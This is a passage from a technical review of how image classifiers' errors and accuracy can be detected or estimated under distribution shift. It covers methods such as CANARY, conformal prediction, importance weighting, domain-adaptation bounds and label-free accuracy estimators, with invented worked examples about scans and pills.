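1. It takes the features of all correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most. Subtracting those directions from an image's features φ(x) leaves the *residual*, r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ), where μ is the average of the training features and the columns of V are the 512 directions.
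2. For a new image, it looks up the residuals of the training images in the predicted class and measures the distance to the 100th nearest.
3. It converts this distance into sᵣ, the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger distance. It converts confidence in the same way into sₘ, the share that have lower confidence.
4. It combines the two as S = w ln sₘ + (1 − w) ln sᵣ. The developer chooses the weight w on source validation images, so the method needs no target labels.

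Suppose w is 0.9 and two images have the same confidence, with sₘ = 0.40. The first has a typical residual for its predicted class (sᵣ = 0.50) and the second has an unusual one (sᵣ = 0.01). Their combined scores are −0.89 and −1.29. The second image ranks the same as an image with sₘ = 0.26 and sᵣ = 0.50. A system with a threshold between these scores would accept the first image and send the second to a person.

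Shin and Kim tested CANARY on 385 combinations of five networks and 77 shifted versions of ImageNet. Its excess AURC was at least as good as plain confidence's in 382 of them, and its largest loss in AUROC was only 0.02 points. None of the 19 other methods they tested was as consistent.

The average gains were small, however:

| Network | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of CANARY | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
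| ViT-B/16 | 85.37% | 85.45% | 0.08 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31% | 85.76% | 0.45 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18% | 84.06% | 0.88 |

Among 10,000 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction by ViT-B/16, CANARY would order about eight more pairs correctly than confidence would. The 385 combinations are also less varied than they might seem, because 75 of the 77 test sets contain ImageNet images with synthetic damage. The gains were larger on the other two, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

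CANARY helps most when a network's confidence is poor at separating its correct predictions from its mistakes, which developers can check in advance on source images. On ObjectNet's photographs of household objects, it gained about one point for one version of ViT-B/16 and almost nothing for another whose confidence already separated them better. It adds only about 50 microseconds of computation per image on a consumer graphics card.

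Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot catch a mistake if the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class. The malignant lesions that lay among benign ones in Bungert and colleagues' study may be cases of this kind. Shin and Kim have not yet tested CANARY on medical images.

### Testing a prediction with small changes to the image

Another way to find fragile predictions is to alter the image slightly and check whether the predicted label changes. Kalita and Singh used six mild alterations: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, a little noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. They scored each image by how often its predicted label stayed the same and how little the classifier's confidence changed.

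Their analysis explains why this often adds nothing. Let γ be the *margin*, the difference between the two highest logits, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered. A label can flip only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the margin is 3, so the label is safe unless ‖Δ‖ is at least 2.1. Confidence already reflects the margin. The alterations can therefore add information only if they move the logits of wrong predictions more than those of right ones with a similar margin. On undamaged images they did not. At a fixed margin, the size of the change separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than chance.

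On undamaged images, the stability score was worse than confidence. With convolutional networks, its AUROC was 81.9%, compared with 87.6% for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

Stability did help when the images contained noise. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, average confidence was 38 points higher than accuracy, and the stability score had an AUROC 5 to 11 points above the margin's. The blur test worked best, with an AUROC of 87.8% against 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes after blurring, the noise probably caused the original label.

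The advantage did not carry over to other kinds of damage. On blurred images, the stability score was about 4 points worse than the margin. Kalita and Singh also trained a score that combined stability with confidence. When they trained it on every kind of damage except noise and tested it on noise, it was only 0.2 points better than confidence measures alone. In the same test for blur, it was 4.6 points worse. To benefit from the combined score, a user would have to know which kind of shift to expect and have labelled examples of it.

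A stable prediction can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one network was right 63% of the time, yet 91% of its labels stayed the same when the scans were altered. Part of the cause was label shift. Scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training data and 25% of the test set. The network recognised only 12% of them, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels. Adjusting the logits for the new class frequencies raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%, averaged over all the networks tested. The adjustment used the true frequencies in the test set, which a clinic without labels would have to estimate.

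### Sets of labels with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels. It guarantees that the set contains the true label with at least a chosen probability, written 1 − α:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here C(X) is the set for image X, and its *coverage* is the probability that the set contains the true label Y. (In selective classification, the same word means the share of predictions accepted.)

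The method needs labelled calibration images that the classifier was not trained on. Suppose a developer has 99 of them and wants 90% coverage. For each image, the developer computes a score, 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. If it is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A photograph with 93.6% for cat and 4.7% for dog gets the set {cat}, while one with 50% for cat, 30% for dog and 20% for fox gets {cat, dog, fox}.

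The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same population as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label. This works for any classifier, though a poor one will need larger sets. The only condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the joint probability of the images does not depend on their order.

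Even when the coverage guarantee holds, it applies only on average. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, give the example of a classifier that has memorised 90% of a population and fails on the rest. Its prediction sets could have exactly 90% coverage and still miss the true label in all of the remaining 10%, the cases where someone needed a warning.

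Distribution shift removes the guarantee. If the classifier gives lower probabilities to true labels in the target domain, more than 10% of the scores exceed the old cut-off. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured the effect on ImageNet-C, where a classifier chooses among 1,000 labels. Each cell of the table gives the coverage, followed by the average number of labels in a set. The last column shows the results of the same procedure with the right cut-off for the target images, which can't be found without labels.

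| Severity of damage | Cut-off from source images | Correia and Louizos's repair | Right cut-off for target images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7%, 2.7 labels | 94.8%, 29 labels | 89.8%, 11 labels |
| 3 | 58.7%, 3.3 labels | 93.5%, 123 labels | 89.9%, 80 labels |
| 5 | 29.8%, 3.3 labels | 84.0%, 266 labels | 89.7%, 339 labels |

Without a repair, coverage fell from the intended 90% to about 30%, while the sets stayed at about three labels. This failure is also silent, because users would see small sets with no sign that most of them lacked the true label.

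The repair uses unlabelled target images to give some calibration images more weight than others when setting the cut-off. The true label of a target image is unknown, but the classifier computes a score for every possible label. Correia and Louizos use these scores to construct two extreme cases, one in which the classifier's probabilities are exactly right and one in which the true labels are random. They assume that the real scores lie between these extremes, and choose the weights that minimise an upper bound on the loss of coverage.

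This assumption usually held in their experiments, but it can fail. The colour-based pill classifier was right for only 10% of photographs at the second factory, where random labels would have been right for 50%, so its true scores would lie outside the assumed range. A version of the method with wider limits avoids this assumption, but its coverage at the highest severity was only 75%. Correia and Louizos warn that the repair can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, and advise checking for a shift first.

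The repaired sets are less misleading but often too large to use. With this classifier, large sets are unavoidable at the highest severity, where even the right cut-off produces sets of 339 labels.

Zhou and colleagues use a small sample of labelled target images instead. They train an *audit model* on part of the sample to predict whether the original classifier is right about an image. If the classifier labels a lesion benign and the audit model gives that label a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for benign and 30% for malignant. They use the rest of the sample to set the conformal cut-off for these new probabilities.

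The original source data no longer matter, so the shift can be of any kind. The average guarantee holds again, even if the audit model is poor, as long as later images come from the same population as the labelled sample. A good audit model makes the sets larger for images the classifier is likely to get wrong. A second version sets separate cut-offs for images that the audit model rates as reliable and unreliable, which brings coverage closer to 90% within each group.

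The price is that someone has to label target images, and those labels would also measure the classifier's accuracy directly.

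## Can accuracy in a new domain be known without labels?

Without labels for the new images, you can calculate a classifier's accuracy on them only by assuming something about how the labels relate to the images, and two reasonable assumptions can give different accuracies for the same images.

### One set of scans, two accuracies

Take an invented hospital where every scan is either dark or light. Half the patients are ill, and 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones have a dark scan. The classifier labels dark scans "ill" and light scans "healthy". For 1,000 patients in this source domain, the counts are:

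| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark scan | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Light scan | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The classifier is right about 450 dark scans and 350 light ones out of 1,000 scans, so its accuracy is 80%. A second hospital then runs it on 1,000 unlabelled scans, of which 360 are dark.

Suppose the change is a covariate shift, so a dark scan is as strong a sign of illness as before. In the source domain, 450 of 600 dark scans (75%) came from ill patients, and 350 of 400 light scans (87.5%) came from healthy ones. In the new domain, the classifier therefore correctly classifies 0.75 × 360 = 270 dark scans and 0.875 × 640 = 560 light ones, which gives an accuracy of 83%.

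Now suppose it is a label shift. Ill and healthy patients produce dark scans as often as before, but the share of ill patients, π, has changed. To produce 36% dark scans, π must satisfy

0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.36

which gives π = 0.1. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. The classifier is right about 90% of the ill patients (90) and 70% of the healthy ones (630), so its accuracy is 72%.

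| Second hospital | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Dark scans | 360 | 360 |
| Ill patients with dark scans | 270 | 90 |
| Light scans | 640 | 640 |
| Ill patients with light scans | 80 | 10 |
| Right predictions | 830 | 720 |

The hospital can count only the dark and light scans, and those counts are the same in both columns. A million more scans would make the 36% figure more precise, but the hospital still couldn't tell which column is correct.

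Under concept shift, any accuracy is possible. Let a be the share of dark scans that come from ill patients, and b the share of light scans that come from healthy ones. Accuracy is 0.36a + 0.64b. If nothing restricts a and b, it can be anywhere from 0% (both are 0) to 100% (both are 1).

Average confidence does not establish the classifier's accuracy at the second hospital. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated at the source, its confidence is 75% on dark scans and 87.5% on light ones, so its average at the second hospital is 83%. Anyone who takes that average as its accuracy there is assuming covariate shift, perhaps without realising it.

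### What the assumptions have to settle

Suppose you know everything about the source domain, including the labels, and exactly how often each image occurs in the target domain. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that you can then work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if your assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for Pₜ(Y|X), the probability of each label given a target image.

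The calculation above proves one direction, since you can add up the expected errors once you know these probabilities. For the other direction, suppose that two candidates, P and P′, both fit everything you know but differ on some images. Consider a classifier that labels an image "healthy" wherever illness is more probable under P than under P′, and "ill" wherever it is less probable. On every image where the candidates differ, this classifier is wrong more often under P than under P′. Its accuracy therefore depends on which candidate is true, and you can't determine that from the data.

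In the scan example, illness is more probable under covariate shift than under label shift, both for dark scans (75% against 25%) and for light ones (12.5% against 1.6%). The classifier built for the proof would predict that every patient is healthy, which would be correct for 65% of patients under covariate shift and 90% under label shift.

The result applies to methods that must work for any classifier. For a particular classifier, different probabilities can give the same accuracy. For example, if 190 of the 360 dark scans and none of the light ones came from ill patients, the original classifier would again be 83% accurate.

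Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. For the second hospital's scans, an estimate of 83% is wrong if the shift was a label shift, and an estimate of 72% is wrong if it was a covariate shift. The same limit applies to conformal prediction. According to *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026), prediction sets built without target labels can be both useful and guaranteed to cover every class in the target domain only if Pₜ(Y|X) is restricted.

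Unlabelled images can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the share of dark scans must lie between 30%, if nobody is ill, and 90%, if everybody is. A hospital with 20% dark scans would therefore know that something other than the share of ill patients had changed. However, no share of dark scans could rule out covariate shift.

Otherwise the choice depends on outside knowledge. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption where the input causes the label. In the scan example the illness causes the darkness, which favours assuming label shift. If the second hospital also uses a different exposure setting, neither assumption holds.

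### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* turns either assumption into an estimate. It counts each labelled source image more or less heavily, so that the weighted source set matches the target domain:

target accuracy = average over source images of (weight × 1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Under covariate shift, the weight of an image is its frequency in the target domain divided by its frequency in the source domain, Pₜ(x)/Pₛ(x). Dark scans have a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 and light scans 0.64/0.40 = 1.6. Weighting the 450 correct predictions on dark scans and the 350 on light scans gives 270 + 560 = 830 out of 1,000, an estimated target accuracy of 83%.

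Under label shift, the weight depends on the label instead and equals Pₜ(y)/Pₛ(y). Ill patients have a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and healthy ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted total of the same correct predictions is 90 + 630 = 720, which gives an estimated accuracy of 72%.

The label weights are harder to obtain because nobody has counted the ill patients in the target domain. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, describe the usual solution, which combines the classifier's error pattern at the source with the mix of its predictions at the target. For the scans it gives two equations, one for each predicted label:

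0.45 w(ill) + 0.15 w(healthy) = 0.36

0.05 w(ill) + 0.35 w(healthy) = 0.64

The solution is 0.2 and 1.8, as before. The equations have a single solution only if the classifier's predictions differ enough between the classes.

Small samples make the weights unreliable even if the label shift assumption holds. With only 100 target scans, the share of dark ones is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, so the share of ill patients could be anywhere from 0% to 26%. Li, Han and Ma found that conformal sets built on weights estimated from 100 source and 100 target examples often covered fewer true labels than intended. They instead compute a range for each weight, and tested this method on data including photographs from self-driving research. The method accounts for sampling error but still assumes label shift.

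### Images outside the source's range

Weighting under covariate shift also requires every kind of target image to occur in the source domain. Suppose 10% of the second hospital's scans are striped, and the source had no striped scans. Their weight would be 0.10 divided by zero, and the source has no labelled striped scans to apply it to. If accuracy on the other 90% is 83%, overall accuracy lies somewhere between 75% and 85%, depending on how many striped scans the classifier gets right. If half the scans were striped, the range would be 42% to 92%.

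Two photographs hardly ever have exactly the same pixels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the source and target samples are unlikely to share any inputs. Covariate shift assumes that a given input is labelled the same way in both domains, so without shared inputs it rules out almost no combination of labels for the two samples.

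In practice, one has to group images by their features, such as "dark" and "light" here. Garg and colleagues show that weighting by groups works if the features contain all the information needed to predict the label, the probability of each label within a group stays the same, and every target group also occurs at the source. These conditions can easily fail. If some scans at the second hospital are dark because of the exposure setting, they still belong to the "dark" group, but their darkness is weaker evidence of illness.

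Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed to learn a good target classifier grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target images.

### A bound with one unmeasurable term

Instead of estimating accuracy, one can try to limit how bad it could be. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit of this kind for *domain adaptation*, the task of learning from one domain to make predictions in another. It covers problems with two classes. For any classifier h from a chosen family H, and leaving out an allowance for sampling error,

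target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is measured on labelled source images. The divergence d measures how differently images from the two domains are distributed over the regions where two classifiers in H could disagree. Estimating d requires only unlabelled images from both domains, although calculating it exactly is often too slow. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves, so it is small if one classifier could do well in both domains.

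For the scans, let H contain the four possible rules: call dark scans ill and light ones healthy, do the opposite, call every scan ill, or call every scan healthy. The last column of the table describes an extreme concept shift, in which every dark scan at the second hospital comes from a healthy patient and every light one from an ill patient.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Labels reversed |
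|---|---|---|---|
| Source error | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| ½d | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| λ | 37% | 48% | 80% |
| Bound on target error | 81% | 92% | 124% |
| Actual target error | 17% | 28% | 100% |

The two measurable terms are the same in every column, and only λ differs. Measuring λ requires target labels, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they ignored λ because one classifier can probably separate positive from negative reviews well for all products. That is a sensible judgement about language, but they could not have confirmed it with unlabelled reviews.

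The bound is also very loose here, and a bound above 100% is uninformative. It is mainly useful for showing what target error depends on.

Reducing the measurable terms can increase the hidden term, λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, warns that reweighting source images to resemble the target can increase λ by any amount undetected. Other methods train the features to look alike in both domains. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example where the training objective of many such methods is at its minimum but target error is arbitrarily high. Stavropoulos improves the bound with a training method that removes the source error term, but the bound still includes λ.

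### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid these terms without target labels. Under covariate shift, a small value for either λ or the divergence does not guarantee success if the other may be large. In both cases, for any such method and any number of examples, there is a shift for which the method has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier with an error of 50% or more. A small λ and a small divergence together are enough, and also assuming covariate shift adds no further guarantee.

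Scan brightness can illustrate the proof for a small divergence. Suppose the source scanner produces only odd brightness values (101, 103, 105 and so on), all from healthy patients, and the target scanner produces only even ones. The family H contains rules with a single brightness cut-off. Because the odd and even values alternate so finely, these rules can barely separate the domains, and the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are, because no brightness value occurs in both domains.

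The target patients could all be healthy or all be ill. A learning method receives the same data either way, and its classifier gets each target scan right in one case and wrong in the other. The error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

In another of their examples, reweighting the training images can backfire. Source scans range in brightness from 0 to 1, and source patients are healthy between 0.7 and 0.9 and ill otherwise. The target scans are all above 0.9. A classifier that calls every scan below a single cut-off ill is most accurate on the source with a cut-off of 0.7, so it calls every target scan healthy. Reweighting makes it learn only from source scans above 0.9, which all come from ill patients, so it then calls every target scan ill. With the same training data, this raises accuracy from 0% to 100% if the target patients are ill and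 lowers it from 100% to 0% if they are healthy.

### Are real shifts this hostile?

These proofs use labels chosen to defeat the method. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, reply that real labels are not chosen this way. If real labels were always the worst case, classifiers would have 0% accuracy in new domains.

They replace λ with an explicit assumption. Their method trains a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the original one on source images and disagree with it as much as possible on target images. They assume that the true labels are no worse for the original classifier than the critic's labels are. The original classifier's error then rises from source to target by at most the difference between the critic's rates of disagreement with it in the two domains.

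For the scans, the worst critic among the four rules is the one that labels every patient ill. It disagrees with the original classifier on the light scans, which make up 40% of the source and 64% of the target. Adding this 24-point difference to the source error of 20% gives a target error of at most 44%, so accuracy should be at least 56%. This bound holds under covariate shift, where the actual accuracy is 83%, and under label shift, where it is 72%, but fails when the labels are reversed and accuracy is 0%.

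Rosenfeld and Garg tested the assumption on 11 image datasets with known target labels. Four earlier methods, including a confidence threshold proposed by Garg and colleagues, avoided overstating accuracy in only 12% to 30% of cases, while the critic's bound held in 99%. The bound was more cautious, differing from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with 7 to 11 points for the earlier estimates. It held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make the two domains look alike. Rosenfeld and Garg explain that such training also makes it harder for a critic to disagree with the network on target images alone.

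This is good evidence that many natural shifts are milder than the worst cases the theorems allow. But as Rosenfeld and Garg note, anyone who uses a method because it worked in experiments still assumes that whatever made it work will hold for the next shift.

A convincing test would therefore fix the method in advance, try it on shifts that played no part in its design, and report how often and by how much it overstates accuracy, since a good average can hide dangerous cases. Rosenfeld and Garg ran this kind of test on the earlier methods. They used all but one of the datasets to make each method more cautious, then applied it to the remaining dataset. The methods came fairly close to the intended reliability but did not reach it.

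The test shifts also have to resemble the ones a user will face. Li and colleagues added a severe label shift by keeping only the two rarest classes in their test sets, and the threshold method's average error was then 36 points in one group of natural shifts. Concept shift is harder to study with public benchmarks because their builders usually try to keep the meaning of each class the same. A hospital could collect more relevant evidence from its own history by estimating accuracy at each past change of scanner or guideline, then labelling some of the images to check how often the estimates were too high.

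## How close do estimates of accuracy from unlabelled images come?

Researchers have proposed many methods for estimating accuracy without labels, most of which use only the classifier's outputs, but none works for every shift. The best methods come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on popular benchmarks, but are often wrong by ten points or more on other shifts.

### Three estimates from the same confidence scores

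Suppose a company has ten labelled validation images and a clinic has ten unlabelled target images. The classifier's confidence scores, in descending order, are:

- Validation: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.72, 0.61
- Target: 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.89, 0.70, 0.68, 0.66, 0.58

The classifier is right about eight of the ten validation images, so its source accuracy is 80%.

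*Average confidence* estimates accuracy as the mean of the target scores, 82.4%. This is higher than the source accuracy, even though the target scores are lower than the validation scores. The classifier was already overconfident on the source data, with an average confidence of 89%, and the method does not correct for this.

*Difference of confidences*, or DoC, starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

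estimated accuracy = 80% − (89.0% − 82.4%) = 73.4%

DoC assumes that accuracy falls by as much as confidence does. In the invented skin-lesion example, confidence fell by 3 points and accuracy by 21, so DoC would have estimated the clinic's accuracy at 89% when it was 71%.

Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images above it equals the source accuracy. Here, any threshold between 0.72 and 0.88 leaves eight of the ten validation images above it. Six of the ten target images are above it, so the estimated target accuracy is 60%.

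The eight validation images above the threshold don't have to be the eight that the classifier got right. ATC estimates accuracy correctly if there are as many mistakes above the threshold as right answers below it, because the two cancel out.

ATC can also use *entropy* instead of confidence. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over all the classes. Probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% have the same top value as 60%, 40% and 0%, but higher entropy, so they count as less certain.

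The three estimates range from 60% to 82%, and the clinic can't tell from its ten images which is closest.

### When the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues proved that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model where only the reliability of a shortcut changes. To see why, suppose a classifier identifies pills by adding two scores for each photograph. The outline score always favours the true kind of pill, by an amount spread evenly between 1 and 5. The colour score adds 3 in favour of whichever kind usually has that colour at the first factory. The classifier's confidence depends on the size of the total.

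At the first factory, colour misleads in 10% of photographs. In those photographs, the total is the outline score minus 3, which lies between −2 and 2. The label is wrong when the total is negative, which happens in half of them, or 5% of all photographs. A confidence threshold of 73%, which corresponds to a total of 1 or −1, also puts 5% of all photographs below it. At the second factory, colour misleads in 90% of photographs. Half of those are still mislabelled and half still fall below the threshold, so both figures are 45% and ATC's estimate of accuracy is correct.

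| | Actual accuracy | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First factory | 95% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| Second factory, sharp photographs | 55% | 74% | 73% | 55% |
| Second factory, blurred photographs | 10% | 74% | 73% | 55% |

In the last row, blur has weakened the outline scores, which now lie between 1 and 3. The classifier is wrong whenever the colour is misleading, but the totals are as large as before, so the confidence scores and the estimates hardly change. Garg and colleagues also describe this failure, in which ATC can overestimate accuracy if the range of the reliable feature shrinks.

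### Disagreement between two classifiers

Another approach is to train two networks on the same data with different random starting weights, then use the share of target images they label differently as an estimate of the error rate.

The rate at which two networks disagree can match their error rate, which makes it possible to estimate accuracy without labels. Suppose that 80% of the networks a training procedure could produce label a certain photograph "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Two random networks then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. Suppose also that these shares are calibrated, so that 80% of such photographs show cats and the rest show dogs. A random network is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

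Under distribution shift the shares are often not calibrated. If both networks learned the same shortcut, they make the same mistakes and agree on them. Two colour-based pill classifiers would agree on almost every photograph from the second factory and be wrong about most of them. (Disagreement can also serve as an alarm, which is a separate use.)

### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used agreement without assuming calibration. They measured how often pairs of networks gave the same label, and plotted agreement on target images against agreement on source images, using the probit scale that Miller and colleagues had used for accuracy. When the accuracies of many networks fell on a line, the agreements of pairs of networks also fell on a line, with almost the same slope and intercept. Agreement did not follow a line when accuracy did not.

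The agreement line requires no labels, so it can stand in for the accuracy line. For ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. A network with 80% source accuracy has a probit value of 0.842, and

0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544

which converts back to an estimated target accuracy of 71%. The true accuracy line, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, gives 69%.

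A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the target images. For every pair, the two unknown target accuracies satisfy one equation on the probit scale:

average target accuracy = target agreement + slope × (average source accuracy − source agreement)

Three networks form three pairs, which give enough equations to solve for the three unknown accuracies. With more networks, the method finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

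| Target images | R² of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife at new camera locations | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

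ALine-D and ATC are about equally good in the first three rows, but ALine-D has the advantage that a user can check in advance whether the agreements fall on a line. They do not in the last two rows, a sign that the estimates may be poor. ALine-D still had less than half of ATC's error there, though plain average confidence did slightly better on the wildlife photographs.

The method needs several networks, but they can be saved copies from different stages of one training run. With such copies, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. The matching slopes appeared only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal. Concept shift can lower accuracy without changing how often the networks agree, so a straight agreement line doesn't rule it out.

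### Scores from the whole table of predictions

Other methods use how the predictions are spread over the classes. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, observed that a failing classifier tends to put most of its predictions in a few classes. They put the predicted probabilities in a matrix, with one row per image and one column per class, and compute its *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values, scaled to a maximum of 1. For four images and two classes, the scaled norm is 1 if the classifier is certain about every image and puts two in each class. It is 0.71 if the classifier is certain but puts all four in one class, and 0.5 if every prediction is 50–50.

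*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler norm, which raises every probability to the fourth power, averages the results and takes the fourth root. When the network seems poorly calibrated, *MANO* replaces softmax, which magnifies errors in the logits, with a gentler function. Both norms tend to rise with accuracy, but converting either into a percentage requires labelled images from other shifts. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) skips softmax and estimates accuracy from the logits, using reference points learned while training the estimator.

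*Optimal transport* matches one collection to another with the smallest total mismatch. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) matches the target predictions to a set of labels in the same proportions as at the source. Suppose half of a company's source lesions were malignant, and at a clinic the classifier labels nine of ten lesions benign and one malignant, each with 90% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 10%. In the matching, five of the ten labels must be malignant, so four go to lesions that the classifier called benign. Each of those four has a mismatch of 0.9 and each of the other six has a mismatch of 0.1. The average is 0.42, so the estimated error rate is 42%.

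This estimate of error is never lower than the one from average confidence, so it is more cautious. It assumes that each class is about as frequent in the target domain as in the source. If only one in ten of the clinic's patients had a malignant lesion, the classifier's nine benign labels could all be right. A variant called COTT applies a threshold to the individual costs, as ATC does to confidence.

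### Errors by type of shift

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with earlier methods on many shifts. The table gives each method's average error, in percentage points, when estimating the accuracy of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, after temperature scaling on source images. ATC used the entropy score.

| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
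| ImageNet, synthetic damage | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, natural shifts | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, synthetic damage | 13.4 | 12.4 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Unseen subtypes, Entity-13 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| Unseen subtypes, Entity-30 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 23.2 | 10.6 |
| Unseen subtypes, Living-17 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Unseen subtypes, Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

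The last four rows come from BREEDS, a group of datasets that merge ImageNet classes into broader ones. A network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise other breeds as dogs. ATC was still the best method on these datasets, but an estimate that is off by 18 points on average would be little use to a hospital deciding whether to switch a classifier on.

Source images reveal little about subtypes they do not include. The threshold balances confident mistakes against low-confidence correct answers for the breeds in the validation set, and there is no reason for that balance to hold for other breeds. The classifier can make many confident mistakes on an unseen subtype that resembles the wrong class. Changes in image quality or style also cause difficulty in these datasets. On Nonliving-26, ATC's error was already 10.3 points when only these had changed and the subtypes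 were familiar.

Garg and colleagues used labelled images from other shifts to correct DoC's estimates on Living-17. They fitted a line between its estimates and true accuracy on familiar subtypes, then applied it to unseen ones. This reduced DoC's average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was only 10.2 points without any correction.

These averages don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low. Lu and colleagues, like Rosenfeld and Garg, found that earlier methods often overstated accuracy.

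Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, retested these methods in 18 settings, with networks saved at different stages of training. The average error was 12.3 points for average confidence, 12.7 for DoC, 14.9 for disagreement, 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for COTT. On unseen subtypes, ATC was off by 7 to 9 points and COTT by 6 to 8. The ranking of the methods varied. On handwritten digits, average confidence was off by 2 points and ATC by 14, whereas Garg and colleagues, using a different network, had found errors of 15 points for average confidence and less than 4 for ATC.

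The team's own method, FRAP, combines the classifier's probabilities with those of an outside model, CLIP, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It then measures how well the classifier agrees with the combined probabilities and applies a threshold, as ATC does. Its estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, only slightly better than COTT's. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's outputs with random ones, the error rose only to 8.1 points, still a little below ATC's, so CLIP's knowledge accounts for less of FRAP's performance than one might expect. FRAP did best on natural shifts of CIFAR-10, where its error was 2 points against ATC's 13. Li, Zhao and colleagues say that its success depends on how well the outside model handles the new images.

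### The widest comparison so far

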